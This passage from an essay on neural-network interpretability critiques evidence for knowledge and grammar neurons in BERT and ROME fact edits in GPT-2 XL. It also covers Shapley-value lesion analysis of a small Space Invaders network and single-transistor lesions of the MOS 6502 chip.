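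Paul also questioned the evidence about what excites the neurons. Among random sentences that mentioned Azerbaijan and Baku, the ones that excited the neuron most also contained the word "capital". A neuron that stores the fact would behave like this, but so would one that detects those three words together.

#### The same search finds grammar

Niu and colleagues ran the same search on grammar. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", and looked for the neurons behind BERT's choice. The search worked about as well as it does for facts. It found one neuron in every case with "these" or "those", and another in most cases with "this" or "that".

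When the researchers set the plural neuron to zero, plural words such as "several" and "both" became less likely, and most singular words became more likely. The search that found the neuron had used only "this", "that", "these" and "those", so the effect extended to words outside the search. On this evidence alone, "plural neuron" would be a good label.

But "scattered" also became less likely. "Scattered" can modify a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", although it is more common with plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

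This evidence is weaker than it looks. If the neuron does represent that the noun is plural, a good language model would use that information to make "scattered" more likely, because the word usually comes before plural nouns. Removing the neuron would then make "scattered" less likely. The result therefore counts against the neuron applying a strict agreement rule, but it is compatible with the neuron representing number. A better test would use singular nouns that often follow "scattered", such as "rioting". A neuron that represents number should not activate on these nouns, while one that tracks which words often occur together should.

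#### Changing probabilities without changing answers

Niu and colleagues also checked how often the edits changed the model's choice between the right word and the wrong one. Removing the neurons lowered accuracy by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points on four sets of sentences. For facts, they cite Yao and colleagues (2023), who tested edits to knowledge neurons on two models and two datasets and found that they produced the intended new answer 1.66% to 47.86% of the time.

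These results show that the neurons usually don't determine the answer by themselves, but the neurons could still store facts. If a model held two copies of a fact, removing one copy might change nothing, as in the OR game. A successful edit wouldn't prove that the neurons store the fact, because changing any component that strongly affects the output can change the answer.

The more revealing tests check whether an edit carries over to other ways of expressing the same fact. Niu and colleagues applied these tests to ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues (2022) that edits the weights of a feed-forward block. ROME produced the intended answer to the original prompt in 96% to 100% of cases. But after an edit that made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, it recommended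 a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

If the model stored facts as a database does, the edit would have changed all of these answers. Niu and colleagues argue that feed-forward blocks hold "token expression patterns", which link particular words and need not amount to knowledge of a fact. The examples support this for the weights that ROME edits, but they are only indirect evidence about the neurons that Dai and colleagues studied, because the two methods choose where to intervene in different ways. Alternatively, the model may store a fact separately for each direction or wording, and the edit may change only one of the copies. In either case, a handful of high-scoring neurons is unlikely to hold the whole fact.

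### The highest score in a game-playing network

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a network small enough for them to inspect its wiring. It has 19 neurons and 51 connections and plays the arcade game Space Invaders. They produced it with an algorithm that repeatedly mutates and recombines networks and keeps those that play best. The network's 12 inputs are compressed features from two frames of the game, and each of its six outputs stands for an action. It averages 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person.

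They removed every neuron and every connection one at a time. They also estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, separately for neurons and connections. Removing neuron 0 from the intact network had almost no effect, yet it had the highest Shapley value of any neuron.

Neuron 0 has a connection back to itself, and removing only this loop did more damage than removing any other connection. The network played badly without the loop, even though it played well without neuron 0 altogether.

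The wiring and the neurons' activity during play explain this. Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". An input called −4 excites it, and the loop suppresses it. Without the loop, neuron 0 becomes too active, and the network outputs "no action" so often that it loses. Cutting the connection from −4 as well restores normal play. Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect and first described it in cats.

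A simplified table, with 1 for normal play and 0 for poor play, reproduces the pattern:

| Connections to neuron 0 left intact | Play |
| --- | --- |
| neither | 1 |
| the loop | 1 |
| the connection from −4 | 0 |
| both | 1 |

The loop adds 0 when we restore it first and 1 when the connection from −4 is already in place, so its Shapley value is +1/2. The connection from −4 subtracts 1 when we restore it first and changes nothing when we restore it second, so its value is −1/2. These values have the same signs as the ones Fakhar and Hilgetag measured. The loop's high score comes entirely from preventing a problem that the other connection would cause. Someone who saw only the ranking might reasonably guess that the loop helps the network aim or dodge.

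Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that removing one part at a time gives biased results and that Shapley values capture what it misses. The first claim seems too strong, because removing neuron 0 alone correctly shows that the intact network does not need it. Single removals do miss the interaction between the two connections, and the Shapley value draws attention to it.

They also measured how much each single removal disturbed the correlations among the neurons' activity. Removals that disturbed these correlations more also tended to lower the score more, but the disturbance had no such relationship with the Shapley values. The agreement between disturbance and score does not confirm the single-removal ranking, because both measures came from the same kind of experiment and neither could detect an effect that appears only when two parts are missing.

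The table accounts for the scores of the two connections but not for neuron 0's own high score. Removing the neuron cuts both the loop and the connection from −4, which does not reduce performance in the table. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute the neuron's score to its loop, but removing whole neurons never cut the loop while leaving the connection from −4 in place. Since the score is positive, neuron 0 must have helped in at least some networks where other neurons were missing, but they do not identify which. They also start from the compressed inputs without establishing what each one represents on the screen.

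They write that a Shapley value "does not show what computations were done by individual elements". They recommend using it to decide which elements to examine, and they used it that way themselves.

### A chip with a known mechanism

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a machine that engineers fully understand. They simulated the 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and games consoles. They then disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still start three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

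| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
| --- | --- |
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| All games start | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

Some of the 186 transistors might be called "Donkey Kong transistors" by the usual reasoning about necessity, but Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading". The transistors form simple circuits, such as those that add two binary digits, and a transistor may look specific to one game only because the other games don't use its circuit while starting up.

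This experiment removed transistors one at a time, and Fakhar and Hilgetag cite it as a reason to study removals in combination. Combined removals can reveal substitutes and interactions, but Shapley values would not have revealed what these transistors do. Suppose the metric is 1 if Donkey Kong starts and 0 if it doesn't, and that disabling more transistors never repairs a broken chip. If any two transistors that the game needs are both missing, restoring only one leaves the metric at 0. The two are therefore interchangeable in the coalition table, and the symmetry axiom gives them equal scores.

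At least 1,560 transistors would tie for the highest score, which would be at most 1/1,560, or about 0.0006. The tie would include every transistor the game needs, whether it is part of the arithmetic circuit or the instruction decoder.

Jonas and Kording also tested whether a part's activity reveals its role. They found transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. They knew from the chip's design that none of the five examples in the paper was directly related to the pixel's brightness, so naming these transistors "brightness detectors" because of what excites them would be misleading. Activity and brightness probably varied together because both changed between stages of the game. The label "arms" for a filter in Inception-v3 is based on the same kind of evidence.

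The comparison with neural networks is imperfect, but the differences should make the chip easier to understand. Engineers designed the chip with clearly separated functions, while training may spread a function across many of a network's components or give one component several jobs.

Jonas and Kording suggest two changes that would have made their experiments more informative. The processor could repeat a single arithmetic operation, so that a failure reflects a known computation rather than everything involved in starting a game. Researchers could also begin with a hypothesis about the parts, since someone who suspected that the chip contained adders could have searched for them.
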